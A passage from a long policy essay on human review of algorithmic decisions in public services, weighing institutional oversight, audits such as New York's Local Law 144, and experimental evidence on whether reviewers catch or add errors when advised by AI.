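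One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, often while a longer plan is under way. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it. They also argue that agents are improving faster than anyone can study their effects on people. This is a stronger reply, because an officer may have to adapt to a new version before she has learned the weaknesses of the last one.

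Nearly all these supports take working time. Every hour the officer spends resting or assessing claims by hand reduces what the agency saves by using the agent.

### Whether an agency can have both review and savings

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, think that this conflict is unavoidable with general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on large language models that can attempt almost any task someone describes to them. Their paper, a preprint that has not yet been through peer review, is about policing. The argument runs as follows:

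1. A narrow tool produces something limited, such as a risk score. The reviewer adds what she knows about the context and decides whether the score makes sense. She does not have to check how the tool reached it.
2. A general-purpose system can do the analysis itself. It might, for example, turn 80 pages of notes about a child into a two-page summary.
3. To find an error in the summary, the reviewer must already know what the correct analysis is, or work it out.
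4. If she can supply the analysis herself, she did not need the system. If she cannot, checking the summary properly means doing the work again.
5. The police force therefore saves labour only to the extent that it relaxes the review.

The contrast with narrow tools overstates how well review works for them, because much of Green's evidence that review fails comes from simple risk scores. The claim about finding errors is also too broad, since checking an answer often takes less time than producing it. If the summary states that the child's father has a conviction and gives the page number, an officer can confirm this in a minute. But if it leaves out a teacher's report of bruises, she will find the report only by reading the notes. The argument is therefore strongest for omissions, which may be the most dangerous errors in child protection.

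The best reply is that people should review fewer cases and review them properly. Ghanem would base a system's freedom on how serious an error would be, whether someone could undo it, how quickly the decision has to be made, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the inputs. He also hypothesizes that, when volumes are high, checking a sample of a system's actions catches more errors than asking someone to approve every one, and he says what evidence would refute this.

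Suppose again that the law lets the agency grant 88 of the 100 daily claims automatically, so one officer has to review only the 12 stops. At 15 minutes each, these take her three hours. In her remaining four hours, she can review 16 of the 88 payments. The agency should choose these 16 at random, because the algorithm would probably leave out the errors it was most confident about.

The agency would then have real review of 28 claims and a large saving from the 72 that nobody reviews. Relins and Birks are still right about each of the 28. The people in the other 72 cases bear a risk. If the algorithm underpays 3% of the claims it grants, about 53 people will receive too little over 20 working days, and the officer's sample will include about ten of them. That should be enough to reveal the fault, but the other 43 will get their money only if the agency goes back and looks for them.

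Relins and Birks also doubt that anyone can reliably sort cases by risk. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about a child. Many small uses can also add up, so that AI shapes much of what a police force knows even though no one classed any of those uses as high-risk. They suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes.

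This objection is weaker in the benefits office, where everyone knows which decision ends a person's income. It is much stronger for documents that pass from one desk to another, because their author cannot predict who will rely on them. A police force could attach the review to the later decision by requiring the supervisor to read the original notes before deciding whether to escalate. But if the summary left out the teacher's report, the case might look too minor to reach her. So the force would also have to give someone a random sample of the cases that seemed routine and enough time to read the original notes.

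## Moving control from the reviewer to the institution

The officer cannot give herself 15 minutes for each claim, order a random sample of routine cases or withdraw the algorithm. Green concludes that lawmakers should stop treating her as the main safeguard and instead control the agency's decision to use the algorithm, an approach he calls institutional oversight. AI4People had also recommended audits and a supervisory agency, but Green would bar government agencies from using an algorithm in serious decisions until they had justified it and won public approval.

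The best argument for moving control to the institution is that managers can prevent many errors at once, while reviewers have to catch them one by one. Suppose a manager lowers the threshold and the algorithm wrongly stops another 2,000 claims a year. Officers would have to recognise the mistake in each file, but the manager could prevent all 2,000 by restoring the old threshold.

Green makes a similar point about Detroit. The police chief who blamed a wrongful arrest on his investigators had admitted that the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. A tool that only suggests leads may be useful even if most of them are wrong, but its users then have to expect a wrong match nearly every time. A more careful detective might have prevented that arrest, but only the police leadership or the city could decide whether to keep using a tool with that record.

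### What the agency would have to show

In the first stage of Green's scheme, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm suits the decision and how people would work with it. Some uses would fail immediately because they cross a red line. Green would ban police facial recognition on this ground, no matter how accurate it became.

For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the task itself, and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The data must also measure the right thing. The benefits algorithm might fail this requirement if it was trained on overpayments that inspectors found mostly in two districts. The table gives Green's starting point for each combination.

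| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

The benefits system falls into more than one cell. Adding up a claimant's declared income takes almost no discretion, while deciding whether a hospital stay excuses a missed deadline takes a lot. The agency might therefore automate the calculation and let the officer decide whether to excuse the missed deadline.

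If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must test them together. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, because these experiments are quick and nobody loses any money, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency must also plan how to monitor the officials and the algorithm after launch, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

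Suppose officers working alone wrongly stop five of every 100 valid claims, the algorithm alone stops two, and officers who see the algorithm's recommendations stop three. The agency could say that its plan would reduce wrongful stops from five to three. But it could not describe the officers as a protection against the algorithm's errors, because their involvement adds one wrongful stop per 100 valid claims. To justify keeping them, it would need another reason, such as giving claimants a hearing, and evidence that the officers provide one. The figures would be weak evidence of how officers perform at work if they had 15 minutes for each claim during the test but only 4.2 minutes on the job.

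Even a realistic test may not stay accurate. Spatola (2026) describes his own research in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Systems that gave direct answers were associated with users' growing reliance on them, and when a system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that tested its officers for a week might miss this, so monitoring after launch matters at least as much as the trial.

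### Who would approve the system

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for this at the local level is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants to use surveillance technology must report on the technology's uses, effects and governance. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting and then votes.

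For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency announces a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts can examine whether the agency took the comments seriously. This is a weaker check than the one in Cambridge, because the agency still makes the final decision. Requiring a vote by a legislative committee would be a stronger check on a national benefits agency.

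At that vote, claimants' groups could ask why the agency had chosen its threshold, and the committee could allow the algorithm to grant claims but not to stop them. If the system later caused harm, people would ask the director why she had adopted it before asking the officer why she had signed. Under Green's proposal, officers could still be blamed, but they would be blamed less when the agency had no evidence that they could do what it asked of them.

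### Auditing before anyone is harmed

Somebody inside the organisation has to produce the evidence for such a report. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) propose that a dedicated team of employees audit a system during development. Outside auditors usually arrive after launch, when the system may already have hurt people, and often see only its outputs. An internal team can examine the training data and intermediate versions of the model, and recommend abandoning the project.

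The framework has five stages, which the supplier of the benefits algorithm might follow roughly like this:

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the system is for and which principles it must meet, such as treating claimants in different districts fairly.
2. Mapping. They identify the people who are building the system and those it will affect, and look for ways in which it could fail.
3. Artifact collection. They gather the documents that show how the system came about, including where the data came from and who chose the threshold.
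4. Testing. They try the system on difficult cases, such as fruit pickers with uneven payslips.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles and advise the supplier to launch the system, change it or give it up.

Raji and colleagues borrow practices from industries with long experience of audits. Makers of medical devices, for example, must keep a design history file that records each stage of development and the risks they found. If the benefits supplier kept such a file, an investigator could trace a wrongly stopped benefit to a choice somebody made two years earlier.

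The weakness is that the auditors work for the organisation they audit. They report mainly to colleagues, who can ignore them, and they measure the system against principles that may be vague. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, so they knew how companies develop such systems, but they were also proposing that companies examine themselves. They present internal audits as a complement to external ones, which can use the internal team's documents.

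### Distrusting the overseers

External auditors can also be incompetent or have bad incentives. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that institutions should be designed on the assumption that some overseers will fail. He takes the idea from democratic theory, in which people can reasonably trust a government partly because elections and courts limit what bad officials can do.

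He applies it both to people who influence a decision before it takes effect, like the officer who must sign a stop, and to those who correct it afterwards, like an auditor or an appeal body. His six principles would mean roughly the following for the benefits agency:

- Justification. The agency shows that its officers and auditors can do their jobs, preferably by testing them.
- Periodical mandates. It changes its auditors from time to time, so that no firm depends on pleasing it to win the next contract.
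- Collective decisions. Several people make important judgements together, so that one person's bias or bad motive has less effect.
- Limited powers. No single oversight body has the last word on everything, and others have enough expertise to challenge it.
- Justiciability and accountability. Claimants can complain, appeal or go to court when oversight fails them.
- Transparency. The agency publishes how its oversight works and how well its overseers perform, in terms that claimants can understand.

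These principles can conflict. An auditor who has just learned how the benefits system works may have to hand the audit to a firm that knows nothing about the system. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

Collective decisions also take more staff time. Suppose each officer misses 20% of wrongful stops and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three would miss about 10%, but would need three times the working hours. If the same misleading score influenced all three, the improvement would be smaller. Laux thinks two people are almost always too few for combining judgements to improve accuracy, though a second person may still discourage misconduct. He bases his estimates of what each principle would achieve on theory and earlier research on institutions, not on trials of the six together.

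He also points out a problem for Green. An agency can count injuries, but people must agree on what a fair outcome is before it can measure whether reviewers protect claimants' rights. A report full of percentages could hide disagreement about what is fair.

Formal checks may also overlook how officers learn their work. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with each other, with developers and with the people they judge. An officer unsure about a fruit picker's payslips might once have asked the colleague at the next desk. A precise-looking score may make the question seem unnecessary, and both officers lose a chance to learn. Developers may never find out that some pickers are paid by the crate unless they spend time in the office.

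Banks draws on research into expertise in fields such as radiology and policing. She does not test whether more conversation would help officers catch more errors. But the agency could find out with a small trial, for instance by giving some teams an hour a week to discuss difficult claims with the supplier's analysts and comparing their results with those of other teams.

### New York's experiment with compulsory audits

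New York City has tried a limited form of institutional oversight for hiring. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing these rules in July 2023.

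For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices by email or put their audits where the students didn't find them. Many could also decide that the law did not apply to them, and 23 of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions said it did not. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a person's. A human reviewer's involvement can therefore exempt a system from institutional oversight. If two companies used identical software,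 one could avoid an audit because its recruiters treated the score as one factor among several.

The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. They report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them. An employer may reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

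Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving a ratio of 0.9, but the audit leaves out 40 rejected applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.64. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits and found that missing data could often conceal ratios below 0.8. Some employers had also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

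The city did little to find such faults. The state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

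The city's list of its own AI systems is also incomplete. According to City & State (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, though a spokesperson said the latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

This experience is strong evidence against audits that employers can avoid and regulators seldom check. It is weaker evidence against Green's scheme, since Local Law 144 does not require employers to justify a tool, obtain approval or test how recruiters use it. Under Green's scheme, an agency would need approval to use an algorithm lawfully, so a missing approval would be a much clearer sign of a violation. But the agency could still claim that its software fell outside the rules, and somebody would have to check that claim.

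Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, will also require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Even a thorough audit of a developer would not show that a benefits agency gives its officers 4.2 minutes for each claim.

### Objections to institutional oversight

New York's record supports the objection that auditors may be too weak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors may be unable to see the supplier's data. Lawmakers could set standards for the evidence, keep all audits in a public register and require suppliers to give auditors access. They could also have the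 regulator choose the auditor, so that no auditor's income depended on pleasing the company it examined. These measures would help, but each needs a regulator with enough staff and expertise.

The approving body may also favour the people who want the system. A legislature that has demanded savings from the benefits agency is unlikely to be neutral about software meant to produce them, and claimants may have few votes and little money for lobbying. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research showing that industry lobbying influenced which tools Local Law 144 covers and helped keep age and disability discrimination out of the law. Approval by such a body could provide the same false reassurance that Green sees in human review, with the added authority of a public vote.

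Green can reply that local campaigners have won bans on police facial recognition despite resistance from the agencies involved. A published report would also give the benefits agency's critics something specific to challenge. They could ask why the officers had more time in the trial than at work, and a committee that ignored the question would have to do so in public. Public scrutiny makes a bad approval harder but doesn't rule it out.

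The most serious objection is that approving an algorithm does not help the people who wrongly lose their income because of it. An algorithm that wrongly stops two of every 100 valid claims may deserve approval if officers wrongly stop five, but those two claimants' cases might appear in an audit only as part of an acceptable error rate.

Laux would give claimants a right to complain or appeal, and Green's scheme does not rule this out. But an appeal may come too late for someone who cannot pay this month's rent. The agency could continue payments until the appeal is decided, but it would then pay some people who are not entitled. Otherwise, someone has to check the claim before the payments stop, and the scheme would again depend on a human reviewer.

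### Using both remedies

The two remedies conflict when a test shows that review makes decisions worse. In the earlier example, officers raised the number of wrongful stops from two to three in every 100 valid claims. Someone who wants stronger reviewers would give the officers more time and test them again, while someone who trusts the institution's figures might limit the officers' power to override, or let the algorithm decide alone where the law permits. The agency should probably try the extra time first if it has only tested officers at 4.2 minutes a claim. If officers still make decisions worse with 15 minutes, their overrides are hard to defend as a way of reducing errors.

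They also compete for money, because what the agency pays an analyst to prepare an audit cannot be spent on reviewing claims. And they can place blame on different people. A reviewer with real power is accountable for more, while Green wants people to look first at those who chose the system.

But each remedy can supply what the other lacks. The officer who corrects the same mistake about seasonal workers 40 times has found something that an auditor might miss, and an institution with authority over the system can act on it. Approval, in turn, can protect her working conditions. Spatola describes American states that are introducing impact assessments and inventories of government AI, but warns that officials can complete such formalities without asking whether reviewers have a realistic chance to examine anything.

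A committee could avoid this by making those conditions part of the approval. It might allow the benefits system only if an officer reviews every proposal to stop a payment and has at least 15 minutes for each, and require the agency to publish the review times. If the agency later went back to giving the officer 100 claims a day, it would lose permission to use the algorithm.

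## Can reviewers tell when the algorithm is wrong?

A guarantee of 15 minutes for each claim helps little unless the officer can use the time to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Reformers think she could under decent conditions, while Green thinks people are bad at it even when they are free to disagree. Most of the experiments support Green, but very few gave reviewers the conditions that reformers ask for, so the reformers still have a good argument.

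### How good a reviewer has to be

A reviewer can correct a wrong recommendation, but she can also overrule a right one. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that she corrects, and f the share of right ones that she spoils. If all errors cost the same, review helps only when she corrects more than she spoils:

ph > (1 − p)f, which is the same as h/f > (1 − p)/p

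Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, so p is 0.05 and the right-hand side is 19. The officer corrects half the wrong ones (h = 0.5) and wrongly overrules one in 20 of the right ones (f = 0.05). Although she is ten times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one, on average she fixes 25 errors and makes 47.5, so the office ends up with 72.5 errors instead of 50.

The table keeps her skill the same and changes only the quality of the algorithm.

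| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | h/f needed | Errors she fixes | Errors she makes | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 250 | 25 | 275 |
| 300 | 2.3 | 150 | 35 | 185 |
| 100 | 9 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 50 | 19 | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 99 | 5 | 49.5 | 54.5 |

An officer who greatly improves a poor algorithm can therefore make a good one worse. If the algorithm made 50 errors per 1,000 recommendations, and she caught them all but wrongly overruled one in 20 of the correct recommendations, she would fix 50 errors and make 47.5, which hardly helps. If she overruled the algorithm only when she could point to a document that contradicted it, she might catch just 30% of the errors but wrongly overrule only 1% of the correct recommendations. She would then do slightly better overall, fixing 15 errors and making 9.5.

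Errors rarely cost the same, however. Suppose the officer reviews only recommendations to stop a payment. Every error she fixes is then a wrongful stop, and every error she makes is a wrongful payment. If a wrongful stop is k times as bad as a wrongful payment, the condition becomes

h/f > (1 − p)/(kp)

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommendations to stop payment are wrong, and the officer catches half of those (h = 0.5) but also overturns 5% of the correct ones (f = 0.05). Her review then helps if a wrongful stop does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a wrongful payment (k > 1.9). Losing six weeks' income probably hurts a family more than twice as much as overpaying the same sum hurts the agency, so the officer may do good even though she increases the number of errors. The same weighting counts against her when she reviews recommendations to pay, because each correct one she overturns becomes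 a wrongful stop. An agency might therefore let her overturn stops freely but require a second opinion before she overturns a payment.

Researchers can estimate h and f with experiments, but the value of k is a moral and political choice. A minister who cares mainly about overpayments could look at the same results and decide against review.

### People and machines together, on average

Researchers seldom report h and f, but many compare the performance of people alone, a machine alone, and people advised by the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input, as in the benefits office.

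They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. If performance were all that mattered, an organisation would on average have done better to use only the person or only the AI, whichever performed better.

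The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at recognising fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. For every 1,000 items, the AI made about 270 errors on either task. People added a net 40 or so errors to that total on the hotel reviews and removed about 170 on the birds.

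The bird result is one of the best in favour of human review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, although they did not test this explanation. But an agency usually buys an algorithm because it expects better decisions than its officers make. If the agency is right, its officers seem more like the people reading hotel reviews.

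In October 2026 the same three researchers released an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers. It covers only experiments with generative AI, systems that produce text or images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers.

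The exact figures are provisional because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, the update and the 2024 paper share almost no experiments, and the newer systems are far more capable. If better AI were enough to make people good at reviewing it, some sign of this should have appeared by now.

### Whether explanations help

Under the EU's AI Act, reviewers should understand a system and interpret its output, so it matters whether explanations help them find errors. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In their update, they linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone.

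This supports explanations less than it seems to. If a machine is better than its users, people who accept all its answers will do better than people working alone. An explanation could therefore produce this gain just by persuading people to accept every answer, including the wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that explanations helped people working with a machine outperform the better of the person or the machine alone, and they treat their comparisons between kinds of experiment as exploratory.

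Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after the algorithm was explained to them and they had used it for several rounds. The article also gives examples of successful review, including child welfare experts who corrected erroneous advice and the many users who spot false statements by chatbots, though those users often have an advantage because they may already know the answer.

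### Knowing when to disagree

Green's own view draws heavily on experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) trained an algorithm on American court records to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear. Given one defendant who did either and one who did neither, it would rate the first as riskier about two-thirds of the time, which is similar to the accuracy of the tools courts use.

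The participants were 554 online workers, who earned a bonus for accuracy. Each estimated the risk for 25 defendants, and a randomly chosen group also saw the algorithm's estimate. Those who saw it still predicted less accurately than the algorithm. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy had no relation to how accurate it was. An agency that asks its officers whether they can spot the algorithm's mistakes may therefore learn very little from their answers.

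A score can also change which mistake a decision-maker tries hardest to avoid. Participants became more averse to risk when they saw risk scores, according to the abstract of a NeurIPS talk on this research, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In the benefits office, a fraud score might make an officer more worried about paying an invalid claim, even if she agreed beforehand that wrongly stopping a payment was worse.

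Expertise helps, though perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

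Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. As a rough calculation, the very experienced group had an h of 0.455 and an f of 0.177, a ratio of about 2.6. With 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, they needed a ratio above 2.3 to improve on the suggestions, so they would have improved on them slightly. The inexperienced group's ratio was about 1, so they would have made the results worse. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong, the ratio needed would have been 19, and even the very experienced group would have fallen far short unless they departed from correct suggestions much less often.

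Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists assessed 200 heart scans, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI recognised all 100 severe cases. With its help, the cardiologists worked faster, agreed with each other more and improved their referrals for further tests, but their diagnosis rates did not improve. The paper lists Echo IQ, a company, among its authors' affiliations, which makes the lack of improvement in diagnosis more credible than it would be from a hostile source.

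### Judging before seeing the answer

If the machine's answer distorts people's judgement, an obvious remedy is to have them decide first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some worked alone, and some saw a simulated AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

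Together, these last three designs significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. People still accepted some wrong suggestions where they would have chosen better alone, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort. An agency that made officers judge first could therefore expect uneven benefits and some complaints.

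The remedy did worse in a recent test on people with medical training. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident doctors still working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Half saw the AI's recommendation before answering, while the other half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation.

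The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but they had altered its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, then none. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the system fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Judging before seeing the recommendation did not help overall. In the last ten recordings, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while those who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time. With 24 people in each group, this is not strong evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes judging first hard to recommend as a dependable safeguard.

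The people who judged first classified heart sounds about as accurately on their own throughout, so on balance they gave up right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led them to doubt themselves instead of the machine. An officer might doubt herself too if her agency had announced that its algorithm was better than its staff.

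Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible tests of successful oversight. People with the machine should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the first ten recordings, participants failed the first test, scoring 81% against the machine's 90%. As the machine deteriorated, they passed the first test but failed the second, doing worse than people without any machine.

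Passing the first test still has some value. When the machine was wrong every time, participants were right 58% of the time, while an automated system would never have been right. This suggests that an agency could keep reviewers as a safeguard against a breakdown, though they may add many errors on ordinary days. Suppose an office handles 1,000 recommendations a day, and its officers always correct half of the wrong ones and wrongly change one in 20 of the right ones. On an ordinary day, with 50 wrong recommendations, they add a net 22.5 errors. On a day when half the recommendations are wrong, they remove a net 225. If all errors are equally serious, review reduces the total only if the system breaks down on more than one day in 11.

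The participants were also poor at reporting the system's decline. Only six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Reviewers like these would limit the damage from a breakdown, but the agency would remain unaware of it. An analyst who compared a sample of recommendations with the correct answers each week would probably have noticed sooner.

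### Recommendations that discriminate

Reviewers may also share the algorithm's prejudice or add their own. Green and Chen's algorithm did not use race, but their participants could see each defendant's race, and it affected their predictions. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's unaided predictions, it raised their predictions 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the algorithm's estimate for black defendants than for white ones.

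Public officials may behave differently. In 2023 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. In one, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find this pattern. They suggested that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the officials' caution might fade.

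The largest direct test of whether professionals correct a discriminatory algorithm comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times, trying to pick the one who had added up more numbers correctly or repaid more of a loan. The applicants were real people, and participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

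About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" algorithm that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" algorithm that used both, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the algorithm might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not protect the applicants, since participants followed the generic algorithm as readily as the fair one. Without advice, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair algorithm, and with the generic one they discriminated against women instead. The generic algorithm also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

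Participants chose the applicant whom the algorithm clearly preferred only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance when choosing between two people, so they were not obeying it blindly. Most would have earned more by always following either algorithm. They ignored much of the useful advice, but the bias still influenced them enough to change who got the job or the loan.

The payments gave participants a financial reason to follow the generic algorithm, so the experiment does not show what they would have done if rewarded for fairness. But this incentive also makes the experiment fairly realistic, since an officer whose manager rewards savings is in a similar position. In later interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

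Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair algorithm to suit their own preferences. Their figures support only part of this. Participants who preferred a certain kind of applicant were more likely to choose one, but this was equally true with the fair algorithm, the generic one and no algorithm, so the fair algorithm neither increased nor removed the influence of their preferences.

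### How fair the experiments were to reviewers

Reformers can say that most of these participants had little in common with a properly supported official. Green and Chen's online workers spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole task, including the tutorial and surveys, which leaves less than half a minute per defendant. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that lay participants in such studies only make predictions, whereas experts make decisions, but adds that lay participants' accuracy can serve as a benchmark for experts.

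Some evidence suggests that conditions affect how well people use algorithmic advice. Vaccaro and colleagues' update found that people from online crowdwork sites gained less from AI than other participants did. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on automated advice. It also cites a finding that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions to others, although accountability did not reliably reduce this bias among the airline pilots in Mosier's simulator.

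The heart-sound trial is harder for reformers to dismiss. Most participants were qualified doctors. They could replay each recording as often as they liked, had the final say on every classification, and had no manager to reprimand them for disagreeing with the machine. They still did worse with a failing machine than they would have done without it. But the trial was small, few participants were experienced, and nobody had trained them to oversee an AI system or given them the power to withdraw it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had relevant jobs and the final say, but their task was to predict who would add numbers quickly, which is not much like recruiting an employee.

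I think reformers have a better objection than lack of time. These experiments mostly gave the reviewer little or no relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The Joint Research Centre's researchers deliberately restricted the algorithm to facts that the professionals would also see. Green and Chen's participants saw the five facts that the algorithm used, plus race and gender. The people judging heart sounds could not examine the patient or look at other test results. Such experiments test whether a person can interpret the same evidence better than a machine, which is the task the machine is likely to do best.

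The benefits officer can also correct errors without being better than the algorithm at weighing the file. She can telephone a claimant who missed a deadline and learn that he was in hospital. Suppose that 20 of the 50 wrongful stops in every 1,000 recommendations to stop benefits result from facts like this, and that she calls everyone before confirming a stop. If she corrects those 20 but accepts false excuses from ten other people, she removes ten errors overall, though the other 30 wrongful stops remain. She would need time for 1,000 calls, and some claimants would not answer.

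This fits the idea of giving people and machines different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found only three experiments in which the researchers had divided the work in advance, too few to establish a benefit. In their 2026 update, human-machine combinations that divided the work did better than other combinations, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the person or machine did better alone. Other features of those experiments may explain the difference, and none of the experiments described here tested an officer who could telephone the claimant.

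## Do reviewers overrule algorithms in practice, and who is blamed for errors?

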